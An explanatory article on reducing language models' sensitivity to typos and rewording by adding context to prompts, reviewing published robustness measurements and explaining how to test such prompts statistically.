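# Adding context to prompts to make language models less sensitive to small input changes

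## The problem and the proposed remedy

A large language model is a program that continues a given text, called the prompt, by predicting one small piece at a time. In most applications, the prompt contains the user's question (the query) along with instructions and other material that a developer has added. The same question can take many forms, because people mistype words, choose different synonyms and paste in text with stray spaces or line breaks. Language models often answer these versions differently, even though a careful human reader would usually give them all the same answer.

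A perturbation is a small change to the input that leaves the correct answer the same, and the clean input is the input before that change. To make a model less sensitive to perturbations, developers can train it further or try to correct the input. They can also leave the model and the input unchanged and add context, which is extra text in the prompt beside the query. Adding context is easy to try because it takes a few lines of text and no access to the model's internals.

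### Tokens, weights and examples in the prompt

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is often a single token, while a misspelled one tends to break into several unusual fragments. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Keyboard errors lengthened the prompt from 48 tokens to 63, and the model's answer changed from the correct 14 to 4, a number it had copied from the problem.

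Making the input longer did little damage by itself in their tests. Fillers such as "um" and "you know" also add tokens, but Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, solved 84.0 percent of the GSM8K problems with fillers and 84.5 percent without. The score fell to 70.6 percent when the researchers put a neighboring key's letter into one word out of ten, and to 56.9 percent when they swapped two adjacent characters instead.

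How a model processes its tokens depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Fine-tuning is further training that updates these weights to customize the model for a specific task, according to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic’s Claude 3 Haiku model in Amazon Bedrock*. A model can also pick up a task from examples without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. The developer puts a few solved questions, called demonstrations, in the prompt, and the model continues the pattern. The effect doesn't carry over to prompts that lack them. A prompt with demonstrations is "few-shot" and one without them is "zero-shot".

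### Accidents and attacks

Most perturbations in everyday use are accidents. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers four types of typing error: a wrong key, an extra key, a missed key and two keys in the wrong order. Its typo generator follows real keyboard layouts and swaps two letters only if a trained typist would type them with different hands. These errors reduced the models' performance less than random letter changes did. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the models' training text contained similar human errors.

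An adversarial perturbation is a harmful change that an attacker has searched for. The attacker can try many misspellings of one sentence and keep whichever makes the model answer wrongly, so the average loss under random typos is a poor guide to the danger. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that make decisions about short user utterances, reports results for both random and adversarial changes. Random typos and a mixture of other noise lowered the accuracy of one model, Jev, by between 0.7 and 2.2 percentage points on average. A few chosen typos overturned decisions that another model, Laya, had made with high confidence. The audit did not attack Jev, so it does not show how much the effects of random and adversarial changes differ on the same model.

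### One question, four kinds of added context

Suppose a clinic's software sends a model this query: "The patient has hyptension. Should the drug raise or lower blood pressure?" The typist may have meant hypertension (high blood pressure) or hypotension (low blood pressure), which need opposite treatments. The preceding sentence in the patient's record, which the software left out, gives a blood pressure of 182/110, far above normal, so the patient has hypertension and the drug should lower the pressure. Without that sentence, a spelling corrector that picks the nearest dictionary word would choose "hypotension", because the garbled word is one letter short of it and two letters short of "hypertension".

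A developer could add demonstrations to this query, such as "The patient has hypothyroidism. Should the drug raise or lower thyroid hormone? Raise." This example shows what kind of question to expect and that a one-word answer is enough, but it gives no information about the patient in the query.

Perturbed demonstrations are solved examples in the prompt whose questions contain deliberate errors but whose answers are correct. For example, the developer might misspell "hypothyroidism" as "hypothyrodism" in a question and leave the correct answer, "Raise", unchanged.

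One remedy is to warn the model in the prompt that the question may contain typing mistakes and instruct it to work out what the writer meant. Zhu and colleagues tested a prompt of this type, which they call "noise-aware".

Supporting text is information relevant to the content of the query. In the clinic, it is the missing sentence that gives the blood pressure. Elsewhere, it may be a passage that a search system retrieved, a definition, or an explanation that a model generated.

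Of the four, only supporting text supplies the information needed to choose between the two conditions. The others can help when the model could in principle work out the intended word from the query alone, as with "hypertensoin". A query containing "hyptension" does not provide enough information for that, so a well-worded warning would at best lead the model to ask which condition the writer meant.

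Even good supporting text can't correct every typo. Surrounding words often reveal a garbled word, as Zhu and colleagues point out, but seldom a garbled number. Among GSM8K problems that their models had solved on clean input, swapping characters made 77 percent of answers wrong when the swap affected a numeral and 33 percent when it didn't. If the clinic's typist had entered 128/110 for 182/110, the prompt would contain a valid number and little sign of an error. Such a typo is not strictly a perturbation, because it can change the correct answer. Some of the errors that Zhu and colleagues measured on mathematics probably occurred because the typo had changed the problem. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues don't put typos in numbers.

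### How much accuracy recent models lose

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a broad recent study from Meta, made small changes to the questions in existing benchmarks and compared each model's accuracy before and after. Its main results come from six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA (mathematical word problems), LogiQA (logical reasoning) and GPQA (graduate-level science).

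The perturbations fall into four groups. Word-level changes include typos, missing function words, split or merged words, and extra spaces. Padding adds five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at the start and end of the text. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote the paraphrases by changing the vocabulary, changing the sentence structure, or rewording the questions freely. The fourth group adds phrases such as a persona or an emotional appeal, which can themselves lower accuracy.

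Romanou and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the questions were still answerable in 2,400 of the riskiest word-level cases. It found five that had lost crucial information. Human annotators agreed with the model 94 percent of the time on a smaller sample.

Each drop below is accuracy on unperturbed inputs minus accuracy under the most harmful perturbation in the group. Accuracy is averaged over the six benchmarks, and the prompts contain no demonstrations.

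| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Word-level drop (points) | Padding drop (points) | Paraphrase drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 73.97 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.53 | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.50 | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.71 | 9.27 | 7.17 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.41 | 7.49 | 6.65 | 0.88 |
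| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.67 | 7.08 | 10.51 | none; accuracy rose |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48 | 9.42 | 21.61 | none; accuracy rose |

These are the worst cases within each group, and the worst perturbation differs from model to model. GPT-5 lost its 9.32 points to typos. Claude Opus 4.5 lost the most points to runs of extra spaces inside the text, and lost 4.28 points to typos. By default, each word has a 50% chance of receiving errors, so mistyping one word in a long question should cause a smaller loss.

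The table also doesn't show which of the two commercial models is steadier. Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks to estimate the uncertainty in the word-level drop, and the intervals overlap, at 4.22 to 10.12 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.08 to 17.22 for GPT-5.

Padding affects the models more unevenly. Adding five quotation marks to each end of the text cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 43.48 to 21.87 percent but hardly changed GPT-5's. Padding with spaces raised Claude's score by 1.46 points. Paraphrasing did little harm to any model except GPT-5, though Romanou and colleagues note that rewording by a language model may make questions easier by standardizing them.

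Multiple-choice tests also miss failures that appear when a model has to write out its answer. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, word-level changes cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37.20 percent to 0.92 percent. The model copied the prompt's broken spacing into its code, which then no longer ran. Perturbations can also mislead someone choosing a model, since a single one changed the ranking of the six open models in 63 percent of cases.

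Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, a later model than Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which both date from 2025. They used four benchmarks and put an error in one word out of ten. With wrong-key errors, the model lost 9.3 points without reasoning and 14.7 with reasoning set to high, where it works through each problem at length before answering. With swapped characters, it lost 5.0 and 8.7. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, so one answer changes its score by a full point. Still, the result suggests that more reasoning would not remove the problem, and that GPT-5's losses in Brittlebench were not a side effect of its minimal reasoning setting.

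*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports similar evidence. Typos in 5 percent of the words lowered the MMLU accuracy of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model, from 91.26 to 86.45 percent. Most of the model's written reasoning suggested that it had detected the typos, so detecting an error does not seem to guarantee the right answer.

Other studies report both smaller and larger losses. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models in French and measured drops of 0.89 to 4.02 points at its heavier setting for keyboard typos. Larger models lost less than smaller ones of the same family. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on MMLU and found an average loss of 7.72 points when words were replaced with synonyms, against 1.64 when sentences were rearranged. The synonym loss is far larger than what most models lost to paraphrase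 in Brittlebench, perhaps partly because Kostić and colleagues also reworded the answer options. In their example, Abraham Maslow's "hierarchy of needs" becomes a "ladder of necessities", which might also make a student who knew the theory hesitate. On their clinical benchmark, where models write free answers about patient cases, all but one of the models lost 2.5 points or less out of 50 with synonyms.

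Some of this disagreement comes from the tools. *perturber* (2026), which presents a software service for generating perturbations, points out that each study uses its own version of a "typo", and that small differences between versions prevent a direct comparison of the scores. It also cites a maximum loss of 12 percent from Brittlebench, but the 23 October 2026 version of Brittlebench gives about 21 percent. None of these measurements covers OpenAI's GPT-6 generation, so how much the newest models lose is unknown.

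### Why look for a remedy without training

Fine-tuning on misspelled and reworded questions is an obvious alternative, but many developers cannot do it. The weights of the leading commercial models are closed, so customers can fine-tune these models only if the vendor sells that service. OpenAI is phasing out its self-serve fine-tuning platform, according to an update dated 8 May 2026 in its *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024). New users can no longer join, and existing users can start training jobs only for some months more. AWS described Amazon Bedrock as the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Anthropic's models, and the model on offer was Claude 3 Haiku, which is much older than Claude Opus 4.5.

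Adding context also takes fewer resources than fine-tuning, which requires computing time and a set of training examples for the task. A fine-tuned model is also tied to its base model. OpenAI's existing fine-tuned models, for instance, stay available only until the company retires their base models. A developer who then moves to a successor has to train again, whereas a few lines of added context can be reused with the new model immediately, though they need to be tested again.

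Fine-tuning also does not make a model steadier unless the training data require it. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, training on clean examples made Laya more accurate than Jev on clean text, by 2.3 points in Portuguese and 1.2 in English. Under noise, Laya's lead shrank to at most half a point, and with the heaviest mixed noise in English, Jev was ahead by 2.7 points.

One model is often used for many tasks. A hospital might use the same model to answer questions about drugs and to sort incoming messages, and training and maintaining a separate copy for each task would multiply the work. Added context can change with each request, so the hospital can include the patient's blood pressure with a drug question, and a few examples of messages already sorted with a new message, without changing the model.

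## How to measure whether added context helped

A developer may add context to a prompt to get more correct answers when inputs contain typing errors, or to make those errors affect the answers less. A prompt can achieve one goal without the other. A single experiment can test both by giving the same model the same questions, in clean and perturbed form, with and without the added context, and comparing the results question by question.

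### Running the trial

The developer first chooses a set of test questions with known answers, ideally real queries from the application. The developer then uses a separate set to compare wordings of the added context, because a wording picked for its score on the test questions will look better than it is.

The test set also has to be large enough. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats test questions as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions, so a score is uncertain even if the model always answers a given question the same way. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a rule of thumb for planning, based on comparisons of many pairs of models. If two models answer the same N questions once each, and each answers a share p of them correctly, the standard error of the difference between their scores is roughly √(p(1−p)/N). The standard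 error is the typical size of chance variation, and a difference has to be about twice as large to count as evidence. At 75 percent accuracy, the difference has to be about 2.7 points with 1,000 questions and about 6.6 points with 164, the size of HumanEval. One model's answers under two prompts probably agree more often than two models' answers do, so the threshold for comparing prompts may be lower.

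Next, the developer makes several perturbed copies of each question. *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2024), a study of small open models, used 20 misspelled versions of every prompt, with five random versions each for errors in one, two, four and eight tokens. It also used 20 paraphrases and 20 changes of layout. Someone should check a sample of the perturbed copies to make sure the right answer still holds. The clinic's "hyptension" would fail this check. The developer should then test both prompts on exactly the same copies.

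The trial needs four sets of answers, covering clean and perturbed questions, each with and without the added context. The clean questions matter because software usually can't detect which queries contain errors, so the context is added to all of them. The model version, settings and scoring method stay the same throughout. Even irrelevant context changes some answers, so a careful developer also tests a prompt with filler of the same length in place of the added context.

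The final test should include types of perturbation that the developer did not use to write or tune the prompt. If the added context contains demonstrations with swapped letters, a test on swapped letters would show only that the model copes with an error it has just seen. A developer who tunes the prompt on swapped letters and wrong-key typos could add missing letters, extra spaces and synonyms to the final test, and score each type separately.

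The model also needs to answer each prompt several times. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar point out in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) that comparing one answer from before a perturbation with one from after it can't separate the effect of the perturbation from this randomness.

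Averaging several answers per question makes a score less noisy, but only up to a limit. Miller works through a case in which the chance of a right answer is spread evenly over the questions, from 0 to 100 percent. Two answers per question cut the variance of the score by a third, and four cut it by half. No number of answers cuts it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. In Wang's analysis of HumanEval, two typical models had to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be detectable from their averages alone. Comparing the models question by question lowered this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowered it to between 2 and 4.

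Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is, to remove the noise, unless the aim is to study the model at that lower setting. At temperature zero, the model always picks its most likely token. If it would otherwise get a true-or-false question right 55 percent of the time, it now always gets it right, and if it would otherwise get it right 45 percent of the time, it now always gets it wrong. In one of Miller's examples, this tripled the part of the variance that repeats can't remove.

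A trial with 1,000 questions, one clean and four perturbed versions of each, and four answers to each version under each of two prompts takes 40,000 calls to the model. A simple check on the procedure is to run the old prompt twice and treat the second run as if it contained the added context. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind, which compares two samples of the same model. If the check shows an apparent improvement as large as the one in the real trial, the real trial is weak evidence that the context helped.

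### Accuracy, drop and attack success rate

The following example is invented. A developer tests 1,000 questions, each with one perturbed copy, and collects one answer to each version.

| Measure | Without added context | With added context |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80% | 85% |
| Accuracy under perturbation | 72% | 77% |
| Absolute drop | 8 points | 8 points |
| Relative drop | 10% | 9.4% |
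| Answers that the perturbation turned wrong | 90 | 100 |
| Answers that the perturbation turned right | 10 | 20 |

Accuracy under perturbation is the share of perturbed questions that the model answers correctly. It rose by 5 points, so users who make typing errors get more right answers. This figure alone can't show whether the model became less sensitive to small input changes or better at the task overall.

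The absolute drop in accuracy from clean to perturbed questions stayed at 8 points. The relative drop is the absolute drop divided by clean accuracy. Chatterjee and colleagues mention that an earlier benchmark, PromptBench, uses it under the name Performance Drop Rate. Here it fell from 10 percent (8/80) to 9.4 percent (8/85) only because clean accuracy rose. The added context improved the model's accuracy, but there is no sign that it made typing errors matter less. The context is still worth keeping for a developer who wants more correct answers.

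The drop can also shrink because clean accuracy fell. If the added context had lowered clean accuracy to 76 percent and left accuracy under perturbation at 72 percent, the drop would have halved to 4 points without any benefit to users who type badly. The drop is therefore hard to interpret without both accuracies.

When an attacker chooses the perturbations, researchers often report the attack success rate, which is the share of initially right answers that the attacker turned wrong. If an attacker had chosen the perturbations in the example, the rate would be 90/800, or 11.3 percent, without the added context and 100/850, or 11.8 percent, with it. The rate is slightly higher with the context even though more of the initially right answers stay right under attack (750 instead of 710). This can happen because the rate's denominator changes with clean accuracy.

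The measured benefit also depends on how hard the attacker tried. An attacker who searched for the most damaging misspellings for the old prompt must search again for a fair comparison, with the same number of tries, after the context is added. Reusing the old misspellings would make almost any change to the prompt look like a defense.

### Comparing the answers one by one

The 5-point gain in the example is a net figure. On the perturbed questions, the added context could have corrected 80 wrong answers and made 30 right ones wrong. To judge whether such a gain is more than luck, the developer can use McNemar's test, which leaves out every question where both prompts were right or both were wrong. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which uses the test to compare two models on Yiddish, explains that if there were no real difference, each remaining question would be equally likely to favor either side.

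A common version of the test computes (repaired − broken)² / (repaired + broken) and compares the result with 3.84, the usual threshold for significance at the 5 percent level. With 80 repaired and 30 broken, the result is 50²/110, or 22.7, which is strong evidence of an improvement.

In a second invented case, the added context fixes 60 answers out of 1,000 and breaks 50, so accuracy rises by one percentage point. The test statistic is 10²/110, or 0.91. If the context had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur more than a third of the time, so the trial provides no evidence of improvement.

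It also doesn't show that the context has no effect. Miller recommends computing the difference in score for each question, then dividing the standard deviation of these differences by the square root of the number of questions to get the standard error. In the second case, this gives a 95 percent confidence interval from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 3. To claim that a prompt makes no difference, a developer has to decide beforehand what range of effects is too small to matter, then show that the whole interval lies within that range. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* takes this approach.

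The test is useless when very few answers change. If only five change, the result isn't significant at the 5 percent level even when all five are repairs. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) compared two commercial models that, in some conditions, differed on fewer than five questions, which was too few to test.

Perturbed copies of one question shouldn't be counted as separate questions, because a model that doesn't know the answer will probably fail on all of them. Miller reports a similar case in MGSM, a benchmark of 250 mathematics problems that each appear in many languages. Treating all 2,500 versions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, while grouping the versions of each problem gave 1.62. With several copies or repeated answers, the developer should average the scores for each question first and then compare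 the averages, using the standard error above or a sign-randomisation test.

Testing many perturbation types raises the risk of a false positive. With ten independent tests at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40 percent if the added context has no effect. To reduce this risk, the developer can name one main comparison in advance or use a stricter significance threshold for each test.

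All these comparisons need a right answer to score against. For open-ended output, Rauba and colleagues collect several responses to the clean prompt and several to the perturbed one, then compare the responses' similarity in meaning within the clean group and across the two groups. They then shuffle all the responses into two random groups many times and count how often the shuffled groups differ as much as the real ones. This method can detect a change in meaning, but not whether the change was an improvement.

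### Measures of sensitivity for single questions

In the first example, the perturbation changed the correctness of 100 answers without the added context and 120 with it, even though the drop stayed the same. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, designed a score for this kind of hidden change. For each question, they compare every pair of prompt versions:

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j} |Y(p_i) - Y(p_j)|}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

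Y is 1 when the answer to that version is right and 0 when it is wrong. For tasks without a single right answer, Y is a quality score between 0 and 1. The overall score is the average of S over all questions. With only one clean and one perturbed version of each question, this average equals the share of questions that flipped, so it would rise from 0.10 to 0.12 in the example.

Zhuo and colleagues used 12 versions of each prompt. A question with one wrong answer out of 12 scores 0.17, and a question with six wrong answers scores 0.55, the maximum. As a rule of thumb, they regard an average below 0.1 as high robustness, though they note that some tasks require more robustness. The score is the same whether a change in wording corrects an answer or makes it wrong. A model that is wrong every time gets a perfect 0, even if its wrong answers differ.

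POSIX, the index that Chatterjee and colleagues propose, uses the probability of a response, so it can register a change before any answer flips. Take N equivalent prompts x₁ to x_N, and let y_j be the model's response to x_j and L_j the number of tokens in it. For one question, the index is:

$$\psi = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{\left|\log P(y_j\mid x_i)-\log P(y_j\mid x_j)\right|}{L_j}$$

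The calculation compares the probability of a response after the version of the prompt that produced it with its probability after another version. It takes the absolute difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, divides it by the length of the response and averages over all pairs of versions. This average is ψ for one question, and POSIX is the mean of ψ over all questions. Suppose the model answers "Lower" to both the clean and the perturbed version of the clinic's question, with probabilities of 80 and 40 percent respectively. The answer is the same, but ψ is 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2.

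POSIX ignores whether answers are correct, so a prompt that makes the model more consistently wrong can improve the score. It also counts changes in a response's wording that don't affect its meaning. On MMLU, Llama 2 7B had a POSIX of 1.12 for layout changes and 0.083 for spelling errors. Some of that gap may reflect how the model formatted its response, because it was set to generate five tokens for questions whose answer is a single letter.

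POSIX also requires the probability of text the developer supplies, which a closed model's interface may not provide. The number of swapped probabilities grows with the square of the number of versions, and a typical POSIX set of 21 versions, one original and 20 variants, needs 420 per question. Both POSIX and the ProSA score fell when researchers added demonstrations.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, work with the chance that the model gets a question right, which they estimate from repeated answers. They designed their two measures for task-irrelevant context, but the formulas also suit perturbations. Let s_i0 be the chance of a right answer to the clean version of question i, and s_ij the chance for its perturbed copy j. With M copies of each of N questions, the average change for a question and the instability of the model are:

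$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}s_{ij} - s_{i0}, \qquad \text{instability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\Delta_i|$$

Worst-tail degradation is the average loss among the 10 percent of questions with the largest losses. Suppose perturbation lowers the chance of a right answer by 60 points on 100 of 1,000 questions, raises it by 60 points on another 100, and does not change it on the other 800. The drop is then zero, instability is 12 points, and worst-tail degradation is 60 points.

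This second figure is often more useful to a developer because it shows how badly the model performs for the users it fails. But if performance collapses on only 10 of the 1,000 questions, averaging over 100 understates the damage. Instability combines gains and losses, and it averages over the copies of each question first, so a typo that helps can cancel out one that hurts.

Both measures also depend on the model's initial accuracy, which limits how far accuracy can fall. Zhang and colleagues raise this caution about GPT-4.1's low figures on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark on which its initial accuracy was only 3.8 percent.

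### Subtracting the sampling noise

Instability and worst-tail degradation come out above zero even when the true success rates haven't changed. Instability uses absolute differences, so chance gains and losses don't cancel. Worst-tail degradation uses the worst tenth of the questions, which will include many that got worse only by chance. For example, if a model gets a question right half the time under every prompt, and it answers each version 20 times, the two measured success rates will differ by 12.5 points on average.

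Zhang and colleagues estimate this noise floor from the baseline answers alone. Their baseline is the question without any task-irrelevant context; in a trial of perturbations, it would be the clean question. For each question, they collected 20 baseline answers and 20 answers with context, two for each of ten contexts. They then drew a pretend baseline and ten pretend context groups at random from the same 20 baseline answers, so any difference between these groups is due to chance. They computed both measures on the pretend data, repeated the process 1,000 times, and subtracted each measure's average from its value on the real data.

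The correction can be large. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, GPT-5.5 had a measured worst-tail degradation of 20.6 points and a noise floor of 10.6 points, so about half of the measured degradation was noise.

As a cross-check, Zhang and colleagues split the answers in two, used one half to pick the worst questions and measured the loss on the other half. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, the loss was 12.0 points, compared with 10.0 after subtraction. The split-sample figure was higher in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark. The worst questions can't be identified perfectly from half of the answers, so the split-sample figure is more likely to be too low than too high. Subtraction therefore probably removes somewhat too much.

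A developer comparing two prompts should estimate a separate noise floor for each. If the added context makes the model more certain of its answers, they vary less when the same prompt is repeated, and the noise floor falls. The uncorrected measures would then improve even if perturbations had as much effect as before.

### When the scoring causes the difference

Some of the measured sensitivity may come from how researchers score answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions and the answer format. They first scored the answers by conventional methods, which either compare the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options or match the response against a fixed pattern. They then had another language model judge whether each response was correct, given the question and the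 right answer.

Measured sensitivity depended heavily on the scoring method. When the researchers compared option probabilities on the ARC-Challenge science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, ranged from 25 to 90 percent across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the language model as judge, the standard deviation was half a point. Hua and colleagues conclude that scoring methods may explain more of the reported sensitivity than any weakness of the models does. Careful conventional scoring also worked on a mathematics benchmark, where a program that recognized equivalent expressions gave results about as steady as the judge's.

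This is a good reason to distrust large effects of layout in studies with crude scoring, but not necessarily effects of typos and synonyms, because the templates didn't change the content of the questions. Some failures are also clearly real, such as the Brittlebench programs that no longer ran.

In the study by Hua and colleagues, annotators graded one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Correctness was the same under every template for 73 percent of the questions overall, ranging from 52 percent on GPQA to 88 percent on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Hua and colleagues interpret this as high agreement. But it is less reassuring than the study's averages, because more than a quarter of the questions were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others, while average accuracy hardly moved.

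A language model used as a judge is also sensitive to wording. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave 25 judges the same items under two equivalent instructions, and ran each instruction twice to measure how often a judge disagreed with itself. Rewording the instruction reduced agreement by more than repeating it did on all four tasks, and on two of them the loss exceeded the paper's own threshold for practical importance. The effect was largest for ratings of a summary's coherence from one to five, at about three times the next largest.

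Bellibatlu and colleagues also found that subtracting the noise can be misleading. If a judge often contradicts itself, rewording the prompt can't lower its agreement much further, so it can look insensitive to wording. They therefore draw no conclusions where a judge agrees with itself less than 90 percent of the time.

A judge that only compares a response with a known right answer is probably more consistent than one that rates quality. When Hua and colleagues replaced their judge with a model from another company, the scores barely changed. Even so, the developer should use the same judge and the same instruction for all four sets of answers.

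Added context can also raise the score just by changing the format of the answers. Suppose the scoring program accepts only "Lower" and the model responds "The drug should bring it down." A demonstration with a one-word answer would lead the model to use the accepted format, which would raise the score on both clean and perturbed questions without making the answers more accurate. That could explain the whole 5-point gain in the first invented example. To check, the developer can count the answers the program couldn't read in each of the four sets, and have someone grade a sample by hand without knowing which prompt produced which answer.

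## Why extra context might steady an answer

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. The margin is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the most likely wrong answer. A model that outputs its most likely answer is right when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative. A small change to the input shifts the margin up or down, and a right answer turns wrong only if the shift takes the margin below zero. Added context can prevent this by widening the margin beforehand or by shrinking the shift.

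### Margins and shifts

Suppose the clinic's model gives the correct answer, "Lower", a probability of 60 percent and "Raise" 40 percent. The margin is the natural logarithm of 60/40, or 0.4. A typo that shifts the margin by −0.6 takes it to −0.2, and the model answers "Raise". These invented numbers show how added context could save the answer:

| Prompt | Clean margin | Shift from the typo | Margin after the typo | Answer |
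|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added context | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 | wrong |
| Context that widens the margin | 1.5 | −0.6 | 0.9 | right |
| Context that shrinks the shift | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 | right |

Widening the margin gives more right answers under noise, but a typo still shifts the model's log-probabilities as far as before. Suppose ten questions have clean margins of −1.0, −0.7, −0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9, 1.3, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. The model gets the seven with positive margins right. If typos lower every margin by 0.6, the questions at 0.2 and 0.4 flip and five answers stay right. If added context first raises every margin by 1.1, all ten clean answers are right, and the same typos flip only the two questions whose margins are now 0.1 and 0.4. The model then gets eight answers right under typos instead of five, but typos lower its accuracy by 20 points in both cases.

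An answer's margin is the score of the correct option minus the score of the best wrong one. If typos lower every margin by 0.6, only answers with margins between 0 and 0.6 become wrong. Context that raises all margins moves some questions out of this range and others into it, so the drop in accuracy can shrink, grow or stay the same. Whether context raises margins or reduces the effect of typos on them matters most when there is an attacker, who can overcome a margin of 1.5 by searching until they find a typo that lowers it by 1.6.

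In *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) add small random noise to the vectors that represent the tokens and approximate the chance that a token's log-probability falls by a given amount. The same reasoning gives the chance that a margin m falls below zero as about Φ(−m/s), where s is the standard deviation of the shift in the margin and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If s is 0.6, an answer with a margin of 0.4 flips 25 percent of the time. Raising the margin to 1.5 cuts this to 0.6 percent, and halving s instead cuts it to 9 percent. The formula probably understates the risk from typos, because it assumes that shifts up and down are equally likely, whereas typos lower accuracy on average.

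### Do answers with small margins flip first?

The flip condition is arithmetic and holds for any model. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), a study of rounding errors in computer arithmetic, states that the top token changes if and only if some competitor, not necessarily the original runner-up, gains more on it than the original gap between them. In a long answer, the model chooses many tokens, and each choice has its own margin.

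Very small shifts fit this condition. Processing 32 texts together instead of one at a time slightly changes the rounding inside a model. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) measured the effect on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, over 32,640 token choices. The top token changed 62 times, all among the 1,405 choices where the gap was below 0.05.

Rewording a question causes larger shifts, and the margin is then a useful but incomplete guide to whether the model will still answer correctly. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-32B on six rewritten versions of each of 399 MMLU questions it had answered correctly. The model got 193 of the 2,394 rewritten questions wrong. When a failed rewrite and a successful one were paired at random, the failed one had the smaller clean margin about 87 percent of the time. A score that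 also used two measurements of the change inside the model ranked the pair correctly about 95 percent of the time, although the researchers had chosen which layers to measure using the same questions.

Hu and colleagues also found that the effect of a rewrite depends on the rest of the prompt. They tested logical reading questions with the answer options in four different orders. Of 32 rewrites that caused an error, 28 did so in only one order and none did so in all four. Changing other text in the prompt can therefore, in principle, reduce the effect of a rewrite, though reordering options is not the same as adding context.

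A margin can also shrink before the answer changes. In an example from *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Qwen3-14B still chose the right answer to a French arithmetic question with some accents missing, but the probability of that answer had changed. Removing the accents from one more word changed the answer.

Added context also changes the margin, even when it is irrelevant to the question. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, found that irrelevant text changed a margin m to roughly am + b. If a were 0.8 and b were −0.4, a margin of 0.4 would fall to −0.08, and the answer would be wrong even without a typo. *A Reality Check of Inference-Time Context Augmentation Methods* (2026) found that even blank insertions flip a few answers.

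### Recovering a damaged word from other text

A text is redundant when more than one part of it carries the same information. If a typo damages one part, a reader can recover the information from another. In a clinical note, for example, a blood pressure reading can show whether "hyptension" was meant to be "hypertension" or "hypotension".

An example with invented odds shows how much this could help. Suppose the correctly spelled word "hypertension" makes hypertension 50 times as likely as hypotension, while "hyptension" makes it only half as likely. Suppose a reading of 182/110 is 200 times as likely in a patient with hypertension as in one with hypotension. Multiplying gives odds for hypertension of 10,000 to 1 with the correct spelling and 100 to 1 with the typo. The typo lowers the probability of hypertension from 98 to 33 percent without the reading, but only from 99.99 to 99 percent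 with it.

Assume the model gives the right answer a 95 percent probability when it is certain of the condition. Then, without the reading, the typo cuts the probability of "Lower" from 93 to 35 percent, a shift of −3.2 in the margin. With the reading, the probability falls only from 95 to 94 percent, a shift of −0.2. The reading hardly changes the margin for the prompt without the typo, so nearly all its benefit comes from reducing the shift.

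This works only if the added text distinguishes between the possible meanings. The clinic's hypothyroidism demonstration doesn't, so it leaves the odds unchanged. A second note with the same misspelling adds almost nothing, and a reading from the wrong patient could shift the odds toward the wrong meaning.

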